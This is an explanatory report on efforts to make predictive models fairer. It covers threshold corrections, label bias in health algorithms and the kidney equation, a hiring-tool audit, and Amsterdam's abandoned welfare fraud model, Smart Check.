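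Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair in two ways. A new method might start from a better underlying model, or it might equalise error rates only approximately while the threshold method had to equalise them exactly. They dealt with the first problem by "unprocessing" each model, which means resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy with no fairness requirement. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They dealt with the second by writing a version of the threshold method that allows any chosen gap in error rates.

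They then took the most accurate model for each task and varied its group thresholds. At every level of inequality in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any other model they had trained, within the margin of error. Some of the other methods took about ten times as long to train. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, but it was useful because its scores were more accurate.

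The finding covers data in tables, such as survey answers, not images or text. Cruz and Hardt say it does not settle whether anyone should equalise error rates at all. Their tasks included predicting people's income, insurance coverage and commuting time, so the experiments compare algorithms under controlled conditions and do not test a working public service.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, came closer to real services. Three of their four cases grew out of projects with public agencies:

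- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, needed to decide which of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect first.
- El Salvador's education ministry had dropout-prevention programmes but could not afford to include every student, so the researchers looked for the 10,000 at highest risk in one region.

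The fourth case used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which American teachers raise money for classroom projects.

In each case the researchers compared the groups' recall, the share of people with the outcome who were on the list. They lowered the threshold for the group with lower recall and raised it for the other until recall was equal, keeping the length of the list fixed. They chose the thresholds on one set of past records and tested them on later ones, as an agency would have to.

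Among Johnson County residents who later returned to jail, the uncorrected models had identified white residents at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black residents. Separate thresholds made these rates about equal. Precision, the share of people on the list who had the outcome, changed by less than one percentage point in all four cases. More elaborate corrections, which used a different model for each group, did no better and were less reliable for small groups.

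Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that equality reduced accuracy so little because the lists were short. When a programme can take only the people with the highest scores, many others just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to have the outcome, so replacing a few people from one group with people from another loses few correct selections. They expect larger losses in programmes that reach further down the ranking, or where the records predict the outcome much less well for one group.

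The fixed list also rules out the worst results from Ontario. A correction that has to fill exactly 500 places cannot equalise errors by flagging almost nobody, or equalise flag rates by flagging half the college. A college with only a vendor's scores could also use this method if it knew each student's group and had past outcomes to set the thresholds.

### Later tests

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used threshold tool, set to equalise selection rates, to eight sets of predictions about subjects including reoffending, income, loans and exam results. Two of the eight sets used the same data. The tool reduced the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 models that started with a gap above 20 percentage points. It increased the gap in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points, but by no more than about 2 points.

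The five failures among the high-gap models were measurement problems. The COMPAS test set, for example, contained only one Native American defendant, whose outcome could determine the whole reported gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the tool reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 models. The last model improved when the thresholds came from records it had not been trained on.

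One apparent success resembles fairness theatre. A loan default model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Correction brought the ratio close to 1, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, when the true default rate was 20%. The tool also changed the optimisation objective, so the fairness requirement may not explain all of the increase.

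Other recent work is similarly mixed. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on artificial records designed to protect privacy and found that corrections to a finished model's outputs remained reliable, while corrections earlier in training were more fragile. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where a fairness constraint leaves some subgroups significantly worse off. Together, these tests support a modest case for technical correction. Separate thresholds often close a large gap with little effort, provided that someone checks how many people the system selects and which errors have changed.

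### Errors in the measure itself

All these tests measure a correction against the same recorded outcome the model was trained to predict. The clinic example shows how this can mislead. Its model found 80% of the high spenders in group A and 60% in group B. Suppose the clinic keeps its 600 places and equalises recall as Rodolfa and colleagues recommend. It moves 80 places from group A patients who scored 0.6 to group B patients who scored 0.1, choosing at random in both groups.

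The programme now includes 64% of the high spenders in each group, so a test on billing records would show no gap. But by the nurses' assessments, it reaches 64% of the patients in need in group A and only 52% in group B. The correction narrowed the gap in need from 33 points to 12, but it also reduced the total number of patients in need that the programme reaches from 380 to 348. The billing records would show that the programme included fewer high spenders, but they would not show the remaining 12-point gap.

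The Ontario study has the same limitation, which McConvey and colleagues acknowledge. The college's definition of failure includes failing courses, transferring to another institution and leaving for lack of money, which call for different kinds of help or none. The college had also run support programmes for years without keeping usable records of who took part. A student who finished only because an adviser helped counts as a success in the data, so a correction that flags similar students scores worse.

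In medical imaging, researchers can sometimes measure the effect of flawed labels by comparing them with better ones. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied models that outline breast tumours on scans. For each of 1,506 patients, they had one outline by expert radiologists and another by software whose outlines were less accurate for younger women. They trained a model and measured how much better it performed on older patients than on younger ones. The gap was 40% larger when they judged the model against the software's outlines than when they judged it against the experts'. They call this the "biased ruler" effect.

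Biased labels can also hide a gap between groups. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately damaged the labels in a set of face images. As they raised the level of damage from 50% to 75%, the gap measured on the damaged labels fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. An engineer who worked to close the measured gap could have widened the true one. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that setting a breast-density classifier's threshold with biased labels could substantially affect performance for one subgroup or for all of them.

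Better labels are usually scarce, so a method that could detect a bad target from a small sample would be valuable. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose one called AEquity in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*. It trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and uses the learning curve to estimate how many records the network needs to learn a group's patterns. It does this separately for the Black and white patients whom a candidate target labels high-risk. If the two estimates differ, the target may be selecting different kinds of patients in each group.

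The researchers tried AEquity on health data in which cost was already known to be a biased target. They used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total, and compared three possible targets. For total cost, the estimates of how many records each group needed differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many as the other. For the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. AEquity therefore indicated that illness was the better target, although models for all three targets had predicted about equally well for both races.

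This is consistent with the argument that two clinics with different needs can have identical records, because AEquity uses extra information: somebody has to supply an alternative target. It also assumes that a good target will pick out similar patients in each group. That assumption can fail. In a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues found a larger difference between Black and white participants when the target was death within one year than when it was death within five, and preferred the five-year target as less biased. But deaths are among the most reliably recorded outcomes, so errors in the records are unlikely to explain the difference. Members of the two groups may have died of different causes or at different ages.

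AEquity is therefore better at raising suspicion about a target than at confirming that one is sound. The researchers say that if every available target is distorted, experts have to provide new labels, which is slow and expensive. They could not test their own chest X-ray data for label bias because they had only the labels that came with the dataset.

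## Audits that traced bias to the choice of target

Auditors can measure label bias in a working system if they can compare its scores with a better measure than the target. One large American hospital had bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients, along with their scores from a commercial algorithm used nationwide. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used these records to trace a racial bias to the algorithm's target. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* builds on this study.

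### A care programme that selected patients by cost

The hospital used an algorithm to help select patients with complex health needs for a care-management programme. Such programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race.

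The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, mainly by counting the chronic illnesses that were active in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

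The readings are useful because a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9) despite being sicker, so the count of illnesses probably understates the gap in health.

An auditor who had only spending data would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Recalibrating the scores to spending would have changed them by only a few per cent.

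The bias came from the difference between spending and illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Comparing average bills would hide this gap, because Black patients had higher bills overall ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had more active chronic illnesses (1.9 on average, against 1.2). Every patient in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest other causes, including problems with transport and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

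The researchers simulated removing the bias to show how it affected access to the programme. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This indicates the size of the bias, but a better model would not necessarily achieve the same result, because the swaps relied on data about the illnesses patients turned out to have, which would not have been available in advance.

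A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three models on the hospital's data with the same method, changing only the target. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores, among patients whose records they had not used for training:

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
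| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the Black share of the group and captured about 40% more of the illness. It also captured less of the spending, which is a loss if the programme is meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of its purpose and call cost a reasonable choice of target. But they point out that care management mainly prevents sudden deterioration and does not reduce costs overall.

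Review by doctors did not compensate for the wrong target. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Filling the same number of places by predicted chronic illness would have raised their share to 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. It counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. Together, they kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

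That result comes from a test on records, and it is unclear whether hospitals ever received the revised score. In 2019 the two sides were working on a broader measure of health that they hoped to include in a future version. Other developers continued to use similar targets. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predicted use of care rather than need for it, and no validation study had compared their performance for Black and white patients.

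Even so, there is a strong case for redesigning the cost algorithm rather than withdrawing it. The records already contained a better target, and the engineers needed no new statistical method. A hospital could keep the programme and most of the software. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "label biases are fixable", but add that producing new labels takes deep knowledge of the field.

### A kidney equation that dropped race

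The equation that American laboratories used to estimate kidney function had a sound target and included an explicit correction for race. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly involves giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how quickly the body clears it, but laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation published in 2009 therefore multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159.

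The multiplier improved the average fit, but it could delay a Black patient's transplant. Patients not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated GFR falls to 20 or below. Suppose a white patient qualifies with an estimate of 18. A Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would have had an estimate of 20.9 and would not have qualified.

Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single multiplier ignored the variation among Black people. Some hospitals simply deleted it. In 2021 the equation's developers refitted it to the original data without race. They tested the alternatives on 4,050 other people whose GFR researchers had measured directly, of whom 579 were Black. The errors below are medians, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

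| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, other participants | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR (Black / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine, no race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, no race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% / 90.8% |

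The errors for Black participants and other participants differed by 3.2 units with the 2009 equation and by 7.6 units, in the opposite direction, with the 2021 creatinine equation. Laboratories that adopted the 2021 equation therefore accepted somewhat worse calibration by group for an ethical reason. The share of estimates within 30% of the measured value became almost equal in the two groups, partly because it fell for participants who were not Black.

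The effect of these errors depends on how doctors use the estimate. A low estimate can get a Black patient diagnosed and placed in the transplant queue earlier, but it can also lead doctors to rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. A high estimate can delay diagnosis. The developers projected that the new creatinine equation would classify about 0.6 million more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, and about 3 million fewer adults of other races. The test is also weak evidence about transplant candidates, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

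The last row of the table suggests a way to avoid most of the conflict. Cystatin C is another blood marker of kidney function, and its level at a given GFR varies less by race. Adding it produced an equation without race that was more accurate for both groups than the 2009 creatinine equation, with a similar gap between the groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, describes similar findings by Hsu and colleagues. In their data, removing race from creatinine equations increased error, but race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C.

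### Who gained waiting time

Refitting the equation left its target unchanged. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, redesigned the decision process. In July 2022 it banned equations that include race, and from January 2023 it required transplant programmes to look for Black candidates disadvantaged by the old equation. According to a timeline by SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, a programme must document that a candidate's estimate was above 20 with race and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test.

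*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after. The Black share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Among newly listed Black candidates, the chance of receiving a transplant from a deceased donor within a year rose from 23.7% to 26.9%. But it rose just as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although neither policy was aimed at them. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every group. This comparison cannot separate the effects of the policies from those of other changes in transplantation.

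Khazanchi and colleagues' quasi-experimental study of 181,314 candidates provides better evidence on the backdating. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had regained waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

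Donated kidneys are limited, so moving some people up the queue could make others wait longer. HCPLive (2026) reports that the study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for non-Black candidates, while transplants were rising slightly overall. A small loss is still possible. Non-Black candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one, so any loss per person would have been less than half the gain and harder to detect.

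Many people disadvantaged by the old equation gained nothing from the policy. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 regained waiting time. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove their case, and others had already received a transplant, left the list or died. The policy also could not help patients whom no doctor had referred for a transplant. ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reports that the gains have since stalled and experts see access to the list as the remaining barrier.

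### Hiring tools that passed in aggregate

Researchers in the hospital and kidney studies could compare estimates with a measure of health, but a large study of hiring shows how much an audit can find without such a measure. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained 4,197,168 job applications from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers, from Stanford and two other universities, kept full control of the analysis.

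Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The target was therefore similarity to current employees. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of those who applied for a position. Employers were likely to reject the rest without anyone looking at their applications.

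American regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide when a hiring process needs scrutiny. A process shows adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the tool passed, as it had in an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers.

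Averages like these can hide opposite biases in different jobs. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana gives the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people apply for each kind of job. The model recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. Both groups have an overall recommendation rate of 55%, but in finance the Black rate is two-thirds of the white rate.

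Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These percentages are adjusted for the number of tests. Without the adjustment, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. The affected positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward.

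The disparities among real applicants appeared even though pymetrics had applied a technical correction meant to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. One possible reason for the disparities is that applicants differed from the people in the training data. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they could not see how the company developed its models.

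They also found a harm that comparisons between groups cannot detect. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than chance would predict. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so different employers' models often judged the same person on the same evidence. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, while ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

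None of this shows that the target was wrong. The games might measure abilities that the jobs require, and applicants for some positions might have differed in those abilities by race. Or the models might have favoured traits that existing employees shared but that had nothing to do with doing the job well. The researchers had no outside measure of applicants' quality, so their data are compatible with both explanations. Under American law, evidence of adverse impact can be enough to begin an investigation without such a measure, but an employer would need one to decide whether a different target would be better.

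### Finding an independent measure

To expose a bad target, an auditor needs a measure of what the organisation cares about that does not share the target's errors. Diagnoses are only a partial check on bills, because both depend on the patient seeing a doctor. Blood tests are better because their results do not depend on the doctor's judgement, although someone still has to order them. Directly measured glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is better still, because researchers can obtain it for everyone in a study by the same procedure.

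Without such a measure, an auditor can suspect a target but cannot tell how much harm it does. The first question in the checklist by Wang and colleagues is whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The readmission models did poorly on this question because hospital use also depends on insurance, local resources and willingness to seek care. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show which patients the models underestimate or by how much. Even AEquity works only if someone supplies an alternative target.

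Auditors also need records of group membership. Only 40% of the pymetrics applicants reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people, stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025. A hospital that removes race from an equation can still audit the results by race, but only if patients' race is recorded.

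Sometimes an organisation can create the missing measure. An employer could advance a random sample of the applicants a model rejected and later compare their work with that of applicants it recommended. The employer would have to judge the work carefully, because supervisors' ratings can carry the same racial and gender biases the audit is meant to detect. This would cost far more than counting recommendations, but it could show whether the model was rejecting good workers.

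No comparable measure exists for crime. Courts want to know who will offend, but their records show who was arrested, and arrests depend partly on whom the police watch. Convictions do not solve the problem, because offences that the police never learn about do not lead to convictions. Surveys can help estimate how much crime occurs in an area, and Kristian Lum and William Isaac used survey data in 2016 to estimate drug use in Oakland. But surveys cannot show whether a particular defendant whom COMPAS rated low risk committed an unrecorded offence.

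An auditor can still calculate how much hidden offending would overturn a finding, as Fogliato and colleagues did, and ask whether that amount is plausible. But nobody can produce a figure like the manufacturer's 84% for a revised version of COMPAS. If a court changed the target from arrests for any crime to arrests for violent crime, auditors could show that the scores had changed, but not that they predicted offending more fairly.

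## Amsterdam's trial of a corrected welfare fraud model

Welfare offices can learn more about the people they score than courts can, because investigators can ask for bank statements and visit homes. Amsterdam could therefore test a technical correction on live decisions. The city had found that its fraud model, Smart Check, wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. It reweighted the training data until most of that gap disappeared, and in 2023 it used the model to screen real applications for benefits.

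Most of the published figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law barred the city from sharing the applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests and city staff ran them. The staff could not reproduce all of the city's own earlier numbers, but the results were substantively the same.

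### A model of what deserves investigation

In Amsterdam, caseworkers check welfare applications for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to the enforcement department. An investigation can delay payments that people badly need, and more than half of investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model meant to take over this first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. People who receive too much benefit have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that preventing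 such debts mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

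The model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", which is not the same as fraudulent. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively, which left room for label bias. More than half of these past cases were labelled investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population.

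### Choosing a measure of bias

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data counted as investigation worthy. No imperfect model could have equalised every measure with base rates this different.

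The city chose the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that groups should bear this burden equally. They thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The chosen measure is also practical, because staff can calculate it without investigating anyone the model didn't flag.

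Even when the shares are equal, however, people who have done nothing wrong can face different risks. If a correction had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who were not investigation worthy would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for their Dutch counterparts, because they made up only 40% of non-Dutch applicants.

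The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern, with more wrong flags for Dutch nationals and women.

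### Reweighting the data

The team reweighted the training data because it believed the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. In an invented example, the records contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were investigation worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 were. An engineer can count each investigation-worthy person as 1.25 people if Western and 0.83 if non-Western, and each person whose application was in order as 0.83 if Western and 1.25 if non-Western. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 50%, so the model gains less from using signs of a non-Western background to predict that someone is investigation worthy. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

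The correction worked on the city's chosen measure. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The correction did not address other groups. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in writing that balancing the data by migration background would not protect women with a migration background, or such women in particular postcodes. The city never checked results for parents, and Lighthouse Reports found that gap later.

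### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model led to more investigations, but investigators were barely more likely than before to find a case that warranted one.

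The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' account, since more investigations with the same success rate would produce more false positives. Lighthouse's account is better supported because it has published the underlying data, whereas the platform's summary gives no figures. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not call the model a success and said the city could not "definitely" say that it was not discriminating.

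In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The council discussed the evaluation in early 2024 and endorsed his decision on 17 April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024, "nearly a year" after the reporting began. The 2024 date is probably a mistake, since the reporters first requested the city's records in January 2023 and "nearly a year" later fits the fall of 2023.

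### Why the correction did not hold

The excess of investigations is the easiest failure to explain. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low because the model was trained on data in which investigation-worthy cases were far too common. Suppose half the training cases were investigation worthy but only 7% of new applications are, and the two kinds of case otherwise look the same as before. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. Multiplying by the new base odds of 0.07/0.93 gives odds of about 0.10, or a 9% chance, so the city would have been investigating people whose applications were very probably in order. Recalibrating the scores to ordinary applications or raising the threshold could have fixed this.

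The low base rate does not explain why the bias reversed. Suppose reweighting had equalised the share of applicants wrongly flagged at 13.7% in both groups, with false positive rates of 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. If those rates had held while the share of investigation-worthy applications fell to 7% in both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged 32% of non-Dutch applicants and 24% of Dutch ones. This would have restored the original bias, so something else must have changed for it to reverse.

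The applicants may have changed. The model was trained on people whom the city had chosen to investigate, and the early test used applications at least a year older than those in the pilot. If the 15 inputs were related differently to nationality among 2023 applicants, weights chosen for the old data could overcorrect. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that reweighting can sometimes make a skewed sample resemble the population, if the sample covers that population well enough. Amsterdam instead used its weights to balance nationality groups within the sample, which did not correct for the difference between past investigations and new applications. Weerts thinks such cases usually call for new data from people selected at random.

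The subjective label may also have distorted the result. In the pilot, enforcement staff decided whether each flag was justified. If they found fault with migrants' applications more readily, a flag on a Dutch applicant would more often count as a mistake. This would be the "biased ruler" that Parikh and colleagues found in breast scans. The pilot's errors fell on Dutch nationals and women, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which may be relevant. But staff judgement also determined the earlier test's results, so the label could have caused the reversal only if staff judged cases differently in the pilot. They may have, since their decisions now had consequences. The trial could not test this, because the city had no measure of a deserving case apart from its employees' opinions.

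The gap could also be due to chance, because the numbers are small. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men (112 people), a 22% higher rate for women would mean 137 women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would appear in about one pilot in twelve. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged many more people than this.

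The data directly support only the low threshold. The reversal could have come from a change in applicants, inconsistent judgements, chance or a combination of these. Amsterdam had chosen its correction without knowing why the first model was biased, and Weerts considers this the main weakness of such methods. None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used these techniques, and several were reluctant to.

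### Objections to the purpose

Some critics had rejected Smart Check before anyone knew how it would perform. In late 2021, the city presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and interest-group representatives. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was "disproportionate". It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor. The developers removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. De Koning doubts the council would ever have approved it, because he thinks its members were too afraid of another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

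De Zwart told the city in early November 2023 that the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also doubted whether a city should use AI on such vulnerable people at all. The pilot supports his point about usefulness, since the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. Weerts explains that usefulness also matters under Dutch law, where a selection method that indirectly disadvantages a protected group is discriminatory if it isn't effective for its purpose.

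The pilot could not settle de Zwart's more basic objection, that it is illegitimate to use people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect. A model that found many more errors and spread its own mistakes evenly would still have done this. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This redesign would change both whom the model looks for and what the city does when it flags someone. A mistaken flag might lead to an unnecessary letter or phone call, whereas a mistaken Smart Check flag exposed someone to an investigation.

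Officials disagreed about whether to abandon the model. The city's executive had argued in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), its 10 October reply to the city's auditors, that a well-designed algorithm can reduce bias and that human bias is at least as hard to detect. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink thought he could not justify continuing after the pilot showed "enormous bias". Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about the decision to stop because it returned applicants to caseworkers who had their own biases. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had helped to develop Smart Check, now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

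The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague how the city could have spent the money on staff to contact residents in person. She also felt that the many technical checks obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling the city considers justified. Council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

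### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam took far fewer precautions. From 2017 it used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and it selected about 1,000 of them a year, on average, for investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, and found that the model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

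The model's code contained a script to check whether groups such as women or young people were overrepresented among the highest scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script, which is why journalists describe the model as untested for bias. However, the city says that similar internal assessments did find bias, which it could not remove, and that it changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021.

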